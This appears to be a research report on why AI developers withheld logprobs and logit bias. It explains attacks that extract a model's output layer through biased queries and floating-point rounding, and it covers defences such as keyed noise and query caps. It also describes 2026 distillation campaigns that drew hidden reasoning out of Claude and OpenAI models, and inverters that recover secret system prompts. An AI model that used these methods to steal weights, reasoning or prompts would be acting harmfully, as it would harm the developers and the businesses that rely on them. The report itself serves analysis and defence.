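Only Google has given an explanation beyond stating a rule, and it covers a single interface. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why the new Interactions API had no logprobs setting and was told that Google had "streamlined" the API by removing candidates. Candidates are alternative complete answers to one prompt. Dong's sample code shows that Google's older interface returned logprobs inside each candidate, so removing the list of candidates also removed the place where logprobs appeared.

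That explains how the setting disappeared from a new product, but Google could have attached the logprobs to the single remaining answer. It does not explain why Gemini 3 models stopped returning logprobs through the older interface, which still had candidates.

OpenAI states rules but gives no reasons in its error message for reasoning models, its GPT-6 guide and its changelog. Anthropic and xAI give no reasons in their documentation either. None of the three companies mentions weight theft or distillation on its pages about the settings.

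### What the timing suggests

There is good evidence that security was a reason Google and OpenAI changed their APIs in 2024. Carlini and colleagues had privately disclosed a working attack, and both companies made their changes before the team published it.

The same explanation is a poor fit for OpenAI's later rule for reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the rule six months after the repair and kept offering logprobs for ordinary models such as GPT-4.1. The return of logprobs on GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to "none" is a stronger objection. OpenAI presents "none" as a setting of the same model. If the same weights serve every setting, the output layer is also the same, and an attacker who wanted it could turn reasoning off. The objection does not apply to GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, where customers cannot turn reasoning off.

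In October 2025, Google closed one route to the logprobs of its 2.5 models but left another open through Vertex AI, so a determined customer could still get them. The change may have reduced casual use or moved customers to a service where Google knows more about them, but Google has confirmed neither.

Fear of copying fits the 2026 removals better, since GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.20 were all valuable models to copy when their developers withheld the scores. But newer models also tend to be reasoning models, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

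### Rival explanations

A wish to keep reasoning hidden would explain well why OpenAI provides logprobs only when there is no reasoning to hide. An answer's probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before it, so they could give outsiders clues to text that OpenAI conceals. GPT-5 Chat does not fit this explanation easily, because it is a variant that does not reason, yet a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that it returned no logprobs either. The explanation also fits xAI less well, because its API has a field that returns the model's reasoning to the customer.

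Reasoning also makes logprobs harder to interpret. Suppose a model works through a yes-or-no question, concludes "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%, and then gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99. Every response will show 0.99 for its answer, although the overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A customer who took 0.99 as the model's confidence would be badly misled. This would be a good reason to withhold the number, but no developer has offered it.

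Engineering difficulties probably play some part. Logprobs make responses larger and can slow them down, and each new feature has to work with them. The empty results with Structured Outputs and the server errors of early 2026 suggest that OpenAI found this difficult. Google's early daily limit could also reflect engineering difficulties, or caution about who was collecting the scores. But smaller companies that host open-weight models provide logprobs as a standard setting, so these difficulties alone are unlikely to have forced OpenAI or Google to remove them.

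Users have also complained about the accuracy of the logprobs they receive. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, one user describes responses that give the most likely token a logprob of exactly 0 (certainty) but also give 19 other tokens nonzero probabilities, so the total exceeds 1. The user believes that OpenAI filters out special tokens, such as those that end a message or call a tool, and rescales the rest. If so, the API returns an altered version of the model's distribution, and OpenAI has to maintain the software that alters it.

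OpenAI added logprobs to its new Responses API despite numerical problems like these, which could make a company glad to drop the feature. Before the change, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* doubted that OpenAI would add them. The user called logprobs "flaky, quantized, error-prone" and suggested that they revealed things OpenAI would rather hide.

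## Do tighter interfaces stop the theft of weights?

Some tighter interfaces block the known ways of stealing a model's output layer, while others only make the theft harder. The attack needs the logits of thousands of tokens for each of thousands of prompts. A developer can hide those logits, add noise to them, limit how many anyone can collect, or alter the model so that they reveal less. Carlini and colleagues proposed defences of each kind in 2024, and researchers have since found ways around several of them.

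### Separating bias from logprobs

The cheap version of the attack needs logit bias and logprobs together. A developer can stop it by refusing requests that use both features, or by making the reported logprobs ignore the bias. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI chose the second option after the researchers disclosed the attack. Most customers lose little, because each feature still works alone, though they can no longer see how a bias changes the distribution.

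Merely narrowing the two features does not stop the theft. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows only the most likely token's logprob and accepts only biases of 0 and −1. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on bowl leaves bowl's own score hidden but shrinks its share of the total, which raises pot's probability from 0.644 to 0.681. The rise depends only on bowl's original probability, which works out to 0.087, the correct value. The rise is tiny for rare tokens, so the logits that Carlini and colleagues recovered agreed with the true ones to only 6.1 bits, but each took a single query.

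### Why hiding logprobs is not enough

An attacker who sees no logprobs can still compare tokens by adding a bias to their logits. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit after the bias. If a bias of 1.9 on "bowl" leaves "pot" as the answer and a bias of 2.1 changes it to "bowl", then the logit for "bowl" must be between 1.9 and 2.1 lower than the logit for "pot". Each further well-chosen bias halves that range, so an attacker can measure the difference precisely with enough queries.

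Searching for one token at a time is slow. An attacker who biases several hundred tokens at once learns more from each reply, because it names one winner out of hundreds. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference:

| What the API returns | Biases allowed | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Any | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
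| Token only, one token tested at a time | Any | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Token only, many tokens tested at once | Any | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Hiding logprobs while keeping logit bias multiplies the queries by about 15 and lowers the precision from seven decimal digits to about five. Carlini and colleagues put the saving from having both features at about tenfold. If prices rose 10 to 15 times, extracting babbage's output layer would cost $120 to $180 instead of $12, and extracting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's would cost $20,000 to $30,000 instead of $2,000. Those prices would deter a hobbyist but not a rival company.

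A better search method alone cannot reduce the number of queries by much. A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If a logit could lie anywhere in a range of 100, finding it to 18 bits therefore takes at least about three queries, and the best attack needs 3.7.

This floor assumes that the logits are independent, but they all depend on one internal vector. Finlayson and colleagues exploit this dependence. Once an attacker has enough full logit vectors to determine the space they lie in, each later vector requires only as many logits as the model's width. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, that cuts the work by a factor of about 24. The first stage takes many queries, but it needs doing only once, and whoever does it can publish the result.

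With a fixed temperature, as on GPT-6 Astra, each reply is a random draw, so an attacker would have to repeat every comparison many times to be sure of the outcome.

### Removing logit bias

If an API does not offer logit bias, an attacker sees only the model's most likely tokens. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an API, and they judged removing logit bias an effective defence.

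A count of unknowns and equations supports tighter interfaces. In a model of width 4,096, each new prompt produces a new internal vector with 4,096 unknown numbers. A list of 20 logprobs supplies at most 20 equations, so the gap between unknowns and equations grows with each prompt. This count does not rule out rough statistical estimates based on a huge number of prompts. Carlini and colleagues also warn that freely adjustable temperature and top-k settings might leak logits, though they did not demonstrate it.

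Restricting logit bias also affects people who use it for ordinary work. They use it to block unwanted words, limit answers to a fixed set, or shift many scores at once to imitate the effect of further training. Without it, an evaluator who wants a plain yes or no would have to ask for one in the prompt and discard answers that don't comply.

A list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses, and Carlini and colleagues expected it to prevent their attack. But repeated bans expose the model's ranking of its tokens. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues recovered an approximate output layer from that ranking.

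### Adding noise

Noise leaves the interface open and spoils the structure that the attack depends on. Random errors push the logit vectors out of their small space, and with enough noise the sharp drop in singular values that reveals the width disappears. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tried several kinds of noise on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The simple kinds failed:

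- Fresh noise on every query averages out. It stopped protecting the width after about 40 repetitions of each prompt.
- Identical noise on every prompt adds at most one dimension to the space.
- Multiplying a prompt's logits by a random factor only stretches the vector. It damaged the model's answers and left the width in plain view.
- Noise sorted to match the order of the logits, so that no token changes rank, revealed the width by itself, even without the logits.

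The sorted noise contained nothing about the model except the ranking of its tokens, so its failure is further evidence that rankings leak.

The surviving design computes its noise from a secret key and the model's last internal vector. Each prompt gets its own noise, which stays the same every time the prompt is sent, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. Some watermarks, which mark a model's text by nudging its choice of tokens, derive their noise from the last few tokens. Boyle and colleagues rejected that method because an attacker could get the same noise for every prompt by ending them all with the same words.

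Before adding the noise, they multiply the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and pass them through softplus, the function ln(1 + eˣ). Softplus pushes low scores towards zero and barely changes high ones, which helps the leading tokens keep their order. It offers no protection alone, because an attacker can invert it. Adding a constant to the scores of randomly chosen tokens was not enough either, since an adapted attack then estimated the width at about 3,600. Every attack they tried failed when they added normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to a quarter of the tokens.

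The table shows how much the defence degrades the model's output. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a second model, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of probability that the defence moves from some tokens to others.

| Defence on Mistral-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
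| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0 |
| Keyed Gaussian noise alone | 55.28% | 3.58 | 0.14 |
| Softplus, then keyed Gaussian noise | 56.55% | 3.37 | 0.50 |

The softplus version appears to do almost no harm except in the last column. Boyle and colleagues generated their test text at a temperature of 0.1, which almost always selects the top token, so the altered probabilities hardly mattered. At a temperature of 1, they would affect every token chosen. An evaluator who measured confidence on such a model would get numbers that bear little relation to the original model's.

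Keyed noise without softplus distorts the probabilities less, but there is less evidence that it is secure. An attacker with far more than the 10,000 prompts used in the experiments might still be able to separate the noise from the true logits, because the noise scatters over all 32,000 dimensions while the true logits stay within the same 4,096. Boyle and colleagues consider this version potentially vulnerable to more sophisticated averaging.

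A developer could also alter only the scores a model reports, without changing the model's choices. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' answers, suggests clipping the scores, rounding them at random or adding calibrated noise. This would make the scores less accurate for people who use them but would not affect those who read only the text. *Let Them Steal* (2026) finds the same trade-off throughout the older work on altered outputs, where stronger protection always means less accurate answers for honest users.

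### Counting and watching queries

Carlini and colleagues suggest capping the number of biased queries for any one prompt. An attacker infers a model's width from the rank of a matrix of logits, and a matrix with fewer than 4,096 rows cannot have a rank of 4,096. With five logprobs per reply, a cap of 819 queries would keep the attacker just short of the logits needed to detect a width of 4,096. Few ordinary customers would reach the limit.

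The cap must not depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal that width. Enforcing the cap is harder than choosing it, because an attacker can open many accounts, so the developer must record everyone's queries and pool them across accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling queries this way creates serious privacy risks. For example, a customer refused on the first attempt could infer that others had been sending the same prompt.

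Another option is to monitor queries for signs of an attack. The basic attack is easy to notice, since finding babbage's width took millions of short queries. But the available detectors are better suited to catching thieves who train a copy on the model's answers. *JudgeStealer* describes query detection for language models as limited and mostly borrowed from older kinds of model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that two earlier detectors, PRADA and SEAT, work best when one account carries out the whole attack and honest accounts send only honest queries. An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, or mixes it with ordinary requests, is harder for them to detect. The paper's own detector compares all the traffic in a given period with traffic from normal periods.

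Carlini and colleagues write that attackers have often defeated detection systems. Detection has little effect on honest customers unless it produces false alarms, but it can't guarantee protection. False alarms are a particular concern for evaluators because, like attackers, they send large batches of unusual prompts.

### Changing or disguising the output layer

The attack works only because a model has fewer internal dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary, so its logit vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues describe a two-stage output layer that would prevent this, with a non-linear step between the stages and an intermediate width larger than the vocabulary. For LLaMA 7B, the second stage alone would need more than a billion weights, compared with 131 million in the current output layer.

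Finlayson and colleagues conclude that designing a model to write single bytes instead of tokens would fully prevent the attack. Such a model chooses among only 256 values, fewer than its width, so its logits already fill the whole space. Users would lose no features, but the developer would have to train a new model.

A less resource-intensive defense is to disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, scaled to look realistic without affecting the model's predictions. The attack then measured a width of 1,024 instead of about 768. This misleads an attacker about the model's size, but the real columns remain among the false ones. If the software draws new random numbers for every query, averaging repeated queries should also shrink the false directions and leave the real ones.

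### What rounding gives away

All the attacks so far recover logits only up to a constant shift. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that this shift can also leak to people outside the company through the way computers round numbers.

Their analysis concerns binary32, a common format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers in this format doubles at every power of two. It is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above. Consider two tokens with logits (30, 28), and then with logits (29.875, 27.875). Both pairs differ by 2, so with no other tokens the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119 in each case. Now add 2 to the first token and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second:

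| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token after bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact sum | 32 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ | 31.875 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ |
| Second token, rounded | 32 | 31.875 + 4 × 2⁻²¹ |
| Outcome | Tie | Second token wins |

With exact arithmetic, the second token would win in both cases. Rounding erases its tiny lead above 32 but not below. If the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, it chooses the first token above 32 and the second below, so an observer who sees only the chosen token can tell the two cases apart.

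Chen and Gong proved that an attacker who knows roughly what range two tokens' original logits lie in can recover both exactly with at most 52 queries, including two to select the tokens. An attacker who already has the relative logits can then work out every original logit for that prompt.

The method succeeded on all 128 test inputs with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in each of three widely used serving programs: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It took about 118 calls on average, more than the bound, because the attacker had to search for the right range. With a single preset range, the method returned correct values for only 36 or 37 of the first 64 inputs in each program and wrong values for the rest.

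The proof assumes greedy decoding (always taking the top token), a consistent rule for breaking ties, and scores that stay identical from one query to the next. The last condition may be hard to meet on a commercial service. When Chen and Gong ran two other models, the scores shifted slightly with the number of requests processed together, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed between batches of one and four. Finlayson and colleagues saw OpenAI's API return varying outputs for identical queries in 2024. Chen and Gong did not test any commercial services, so it is unknown how many are vulnerable.

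Researchers also extracted the complete output layer of a tiny story-writing model from chosen tokens alone, up to the usual unknown matrix. The model has 512 tokens and a width of 64, and the extraction took about 1.4 million token choices. The ordinary search over biases used about 98% of those choices and recovered everything except a single row of 64 numbers shared by every token. Rounding revealed that row, which has no effect on the probabilities and is of little use to a thief. The experiment confirms that hiding logprobs does not protect the layer.

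The software can close the rounding leak simply by subtracting the highest logit from all of them before it adds any bias. Both example pairs then become (0, −2), and no later query can distinguish them. In a test with 38,968 comparisons, this removed all 2,578 differences that had revealed the shift, whereas subtracting after the bias removed none. Users should hardly notice the change, since none of 9,216 random biases led to a different token, and differences appeared only when the bias brought two tokens to an exact tie. A developer would have to check penalties for repeated words, whose effect can depend on the shift. The fix does not stop the search for relative logits.

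### Which restrictions remove the channel

Of these changes, only removing every control over individual tokens and building a model without the bottleneck close the known route to the output layer. The evidence for the first is that no attack against it is known, while the second has a mathematical basis. Separating bias from logprobs, hiding logprobs, capping queries and detecting abuse all make the theft harder, some of them considerably. Keyed noise may do more, but it hasn't been tested for long and it distorts the probabilities that evaluators want to measure.

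By this standard, withholding logit bias is what protects the weights, and it is not the restriction that developers have adopted most widely. Claude and the newer Grok models offer neither logprobs nor a working logit bias, but the lack of logit bias alone would have blocked the attacks. Older Grok models returned eight logprobs without supporting logit bias, and none of the attacks above could recover the output layer from that. The risk of weight theft therefore gave xAI little reason to withdraw logprobs from Grok 4.20.

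## Does hiding probabilities stop rivals copying a model or reading its prompts?

Hiding probabilities does not stop a rival from copying a model, because the rival can train on the model's text instead. The largest copying campaigns that became public in 2026 targeted Claude, which has never returned log probabilities. Hiding probabilities does more to protect secret prompts, although attackers can recover some prompts from text as well.

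### Learning from scores and from text

In distillation, the original model is called the "teacher" and the copy the "student". How much the student can learn from one query depends on what the teacher's API returns. If it returns the full distribution, training can move all the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at once. The remaining gap is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is calculated by multiplying each of the teacher's probabilities by the teacher's logprob minus the student's, then adding up the results. A perfect copy would have a divergence of 0, while a student that gave each of the four toy tokens a probability of 0.25 would have a divergence of about 0.44 from the toy model.

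With top-2 output, the student has targets for "pot" and "pan", and the rival knows only that "bowl" and "spoon" share the remaining 0.119. With text alone, the student gets a single token, usually "pot", and training makes that token more likely. Repeated sampling would slowly reveal the same distribution.

However, the text of a worked answer to a maths problem gives the student every step of the solution, whereas scores computed on the question alone show little more than how the teacher might begin.

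### What a top-k list leaves undetermined

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a single top-k list leaves unknown. They found the greatest total variation distance between any two distributions that fit the list. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

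They start with an API that returns unnormalised logits for the top k tokens. The user doesn't know the total by which softmax divides, and knows only that no hidden logit is higher than the lowest visible one, τ. If V is the size of the vocabulary and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits, the greatest distance is

U = (V − k) · exp(τ) / (Z + (V − k) · exp(τ))

For the toy model with top-2 output, the visible logits are 2 and 1, so τ is 1 and Z is 10.107. At one extreme, bowl and spoon have no probability, which leaves pot with 0.731 and pan with 0.269. At the other extreme, bowl and spoon are as probable as pan, so pot has 0.475 and the other three have 0.175 each. U is the distance between these two distributions, which is 0.35.

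No other pair is further apart. The visible tokens keep the same proportions to each other in every distribution that fits the list. If two such distributions give the hidden tokens total probabilities of t and s, the visible tokens add |t − s| to the sum of differences and the hidden tokens add at most t + s. Half of the sum is therefore at most the larger of t and s, which cannot exceed U.

Commercial APIs usually return normalised logprobs, which leave much less uncertainty about the hidden probabilities. The user can calculate the total probability of the hidden tokens, so the distributions consistent with the API's output differ only in how they divide that total among those tokens. For the toy model, the greatest distance falls from 0.35 to 0.119.

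The difference is larger on a real model. Nie and colleagues measured both quantities at 3,200 positions in Qwen3-0.6B, an open model, after training it further on maths. U averaged 0.908 with 20 unnormalised scores, while the hidden probability averaged 0.176 with 20 normalised logprobs. U is so high because its formula allows each of the other 151,916 tokens in the vocabulary to be as likely as the twentieth. Citing 0.908 as the protection that a commercial API provides would overstate it about fivefold.

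Nie and colleagues also calculated a minimum error for an attacker who has only unnormalised scores. This attacker must guess how much probability to reserve for the hidden tokens. The error is large if the attacker reserves a lot and those tokens have none, or reserves little and they have the maximum, U. When U is 0.908, the best compromise is to reserve 0.416. This gives a KL divergence of 0.538 at both extremes, and no method using only those scores can guarantee a smaller one.

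These limits apply to one list at a time. An attacker who can use logit bias can push hidden tokens into the list, and one who knows which public model the teacher started from can rule out many possibilities. If no hidden logit had risen by more than 1 during the extra training, U would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. But in this experiment the logits often moved much further, and at 21% of positions at least one hidden logit rose by more than 5.

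An attacker might also combine evidence from many prompts. The theorem by Golowich and colleagues shows that this can work in polynomial time when the API returns every probability. It does not cover top-k lists. Nie and colleagues accept that the low-rank structure of logits might let an attacker get around their limits, but neither team has shown how.

### How much skill each kind of access transfers

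The teacher in the main experiment was the same Qwen model after extra training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each student started from the original model, and Nie and colleagues measured how much of the 40.6-point gain it recovered.

| What the student learned from | Training text | Accuracy | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
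| No teacher | Wikipedia | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores, simplest method | Wikipedia | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k scores, closest match to teacher | Wikipedia | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k scores | Maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Teacher's written answers | Maths questions | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written answers and logits | Both | 45.7% | 102.6% |

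On the maths questions, top-k scores recovered 12% of the gain, full logits recovered 56%, and the text of just 2,000 worked answers recovered 96%. An API that hid every score but returned the answers would therefore have protected almost none of the teacher's added skill.

Top-k scores can transfer more than the 12% figure suggests. A student with no teacher recovered 8%, so the scores may have contributed very little in that run. When the training text was Wikipedia, the simplest top-k method recovered 28% of the maths gain, more than full logits did on the same text. Nie and colleagues suggest that this method better preserved the teacher's top-ranked token but distorted the rest of the distribution. Its student was further from the teacher by KL divergence than the student trained without one. A close match on general text is also a poor guide to how much skill a rival has copied, since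 the student trained on full logits from Wikipedia closed 97% of the KL gap but recovered only 15% of the maths gain.

The benefit of hiding the lower scores also depends on the task. When the teacher had learned to write short programs, top-k scores recovered 46% of its gain and full logits recovered 44%, which is not a meaningful difference. Text again recovered all of the gain.

These results come from a very small teacher, with three runs of each method. The students also started from the same model as their teacher, an advantage most rivals would lack. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the top-k methods brought the student no closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did, and full logits helped only slightly. That test measured only how well the distributions matched, so it is still unknown how much skill a rival's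 quite different model would gain from the scores.

For a developer that already sells text, the important comparison is between text alone and text with logits. Adding logits raised accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%, a small gain given the variation between runs. But the experiment did not test whether a rival with logits would need fewer answers, which could help it avoid detection.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

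Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies sought Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to provide a reward signal for training its own models.

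By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning that Claude wrote out on instruction |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answers to its own customers' requests, and hidden reasoning |
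| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answers to its own customers' requests, and hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Captured reasoning, which Claude cleaned up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed conversations and coding sessions |

Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning between tags before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to keep the reasoning private. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the raw reasoning, and users can send this reference back in later requests. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

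Claude returns no logprobs, so these campaigns show that withholding them doesn't prevent large-scale copying. Rivals might still use logprobs if they were available.

OpenAI reported a similar campaign on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it began in the first week of July and sought the models' protected reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign without offering hard evidence. OpenAI's API does not return logprobs while a model is reasoning, so the requests that drew out this reasoning could not also have returned logprobs.

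The record is less clear for other models. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among their targets. They trace the activity to at least late 2024, when some of those models still offered logprobs. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini. Some of these operators could have collected logprobs too, though the advisory emphasises the extraction of reasoning.

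China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations factually and legally groundless on 9 September and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Developers now concentrate their defences on the reasoning. 许 reports Anthropic's estimate of how much the reasoning helps a copier in the Chinese-language article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The summaries therefore made the stolen data less useful, but the student model still performed well at programming.

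Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. As 许 explains, API accounts created after 31 August can no longer edit the earlier context of a conversation with the newest models. Classifiers also block attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests. These measures did not involve logprobs, so a developer can apparently reduce copying a great deal without restricting them. However, an evaluator who opens a new account and tries to rewrite earlier turns to see how Claude's behaviour changes would face the same restriction as a copier.

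### Recovering hidden prompts

Many companies build products by giving a model secret instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's message. These instructions change the model's probabilities even when the reply shows no sign of them. For example, a model told to recommend one brand of cookware would give that brand's name a higher probability, even in an answer that does not mention it.

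Morris and colleagues exploited this with a method called Logit2Text, which trains a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the full distribution it produced for one token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to many tokens in a row, since some parts of a prompt affect only the later parts of an answer.

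Nazir and colleagues made this practical by using the same property that exposes the output layer. Because of that property, an attacker needs only slightly more logprobs than the model's width. In the toy model, whose width is 2, three logprobs are enough. The logprobs of pot and pan are higher than that of spoon by 3 and 2, and these differences determine the internal vector (1, 1) up to a fixed unknown matrix. An inverter that learns from examples does not need to know that matrix. Some choices of tokens reveal less, however. If bowl replaced spoon, the differences would be 2 and 1, and the first would be twice the second for every prompt, so the attacker would lose half the information. Nazir and colleagues avoid this by choosing tokens at random and adding 100 extra ones.

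For gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs per position from 100,277 to about 4,600. The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The inverters had trained on prompts like those in the "general instructions" column but not on the other two kinds.

| Method | Reads | General instructions | Coding requests | Questions to an assistant |
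|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its prompt | Text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output-to-prompt inverter | Text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Logit2Text, tuned for this model | Probabilities, one position | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities, 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Hiding the probabilities would therefore have given real but incomplete protection, reducing exact recovery from 51% to 21% on general instructions and from 60% to 17% on coding prompts. The protection also depends on how readily the model repeats its prompt. With the original Llama 2, before Meta trained it to chat, the best of several requests to reveal the prompt recovered 61.5% of coding prompts, while the probability method recovered 48.1%. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was more resistant, and the probability method recovered only 21.6% of its coding prompts.

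Attacking a commercial model would be much harder than attacking one the researchers ran themselves. They trained their inverter on 2 million prompts, with 16 positions for each. Each position requires 4,600 logprobs and each query returns four, so collecting that data from gpt-3.5-turbo would have taken about 37 billion queries. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to transfer a trained inverter to another model without further training, which would avoid most of these queries.

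The attacker also needs the probabilities of specific tokens, which on OpenAI's API requires logit bias. Removing logit bias would block this form of the attack, even if the API still returned a short list of logprobs. People who use a finished product usually see only its text, so they could run the attack only if the product's maker passed the probabilities on. An investigator could also use the technique for oversight, to detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.

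### Recovering facts about the input

Even a short top-k list can contain information the user didn't ask for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and asked whether each image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The models had to reply in one word. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the image from the logits for that word.

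One of their datasets consisted of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects. These are the probes' accuracies for the object in question with LLaVA-7B, one of the three models. For the top-20 row, the researchers hid every score below the top 20 by replacing it with the 20th-highest score.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
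| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Top 20 logits | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| About 500 logits or more | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| The model's internal state | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A few hundred logits thus revealed nearly as much about the object as the model's internal state did. The top 20 revealed less, but still allowed predictions well above chance. Some of this is unsurprising, since a question about a blue sphere already states the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes named in the question from the rest. The probes predicted both kinds better than chance, and the named ones more accurately.

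Information about the rest of the image was harder to recover from a short list of logits. The researchers tested whether a probe could detect a person in ordinary photographs when the question was about something else. For LLaVA-7B, the probe's accuracy was 0.62 with the top 20 logits, 0.92 with several hundred and 0.94 with the internal state, compared with 0.50 for guessing. So capping access at 20 logits removed most of this leak.

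On two of the tasks, the attack's probes performed better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, even with only the top 20 logits, and improved little beyond about 5,000. The person who sends an image usually knows what is in it, so the leak matters mainly when someone else can see the scores, for example if a service publishes its confidence in a decision about a private photograph. Withholding the scores would not remove the risk completely, because anyone able to repeat the same query many times could estimate the larger probabilities from the answers.

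## What do evaluators measure with token probabilities?

Evaluators use token probabilities to score benchmarks without generating text, remove sampling noise from results, check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and estimate how often the model does something rare. These methods work best when the model answers immediately, and most are much less useful on reasoning models.

### Scoring answers without generating them

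An evaluator can grade a multiple-choice question without asking the model to write anything. The model computes how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the evaluator counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For a question x and an answer a made of n tokens, the score is the log-likelihood:

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

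When an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each extra token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, because no log-probability can be above zero. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that this method may therefore often pick the shortest answer, and describes several corrections.

Suppose the question is "What do you use to serve soup from a pot?" The model gives the two tokens of "a fork" logprobs of −1.0 and −2.0. It gives the five tokens of "a long-handled ladle" logprobs of −1.0, −1.5, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.8.

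| Score | "a fork" | "a long-handled ladle" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −3.0 | −4.0 | fork |
| Divided by number of tokens (2 and 5) | −1.5 | −0.8 | ladle |
| Divided by number of characters (6 and 20) | −0.5 | −0.2 | ladle |
| Minus the log-likelihood without the question (−8 and −13) | 5 | 9 | ladle |

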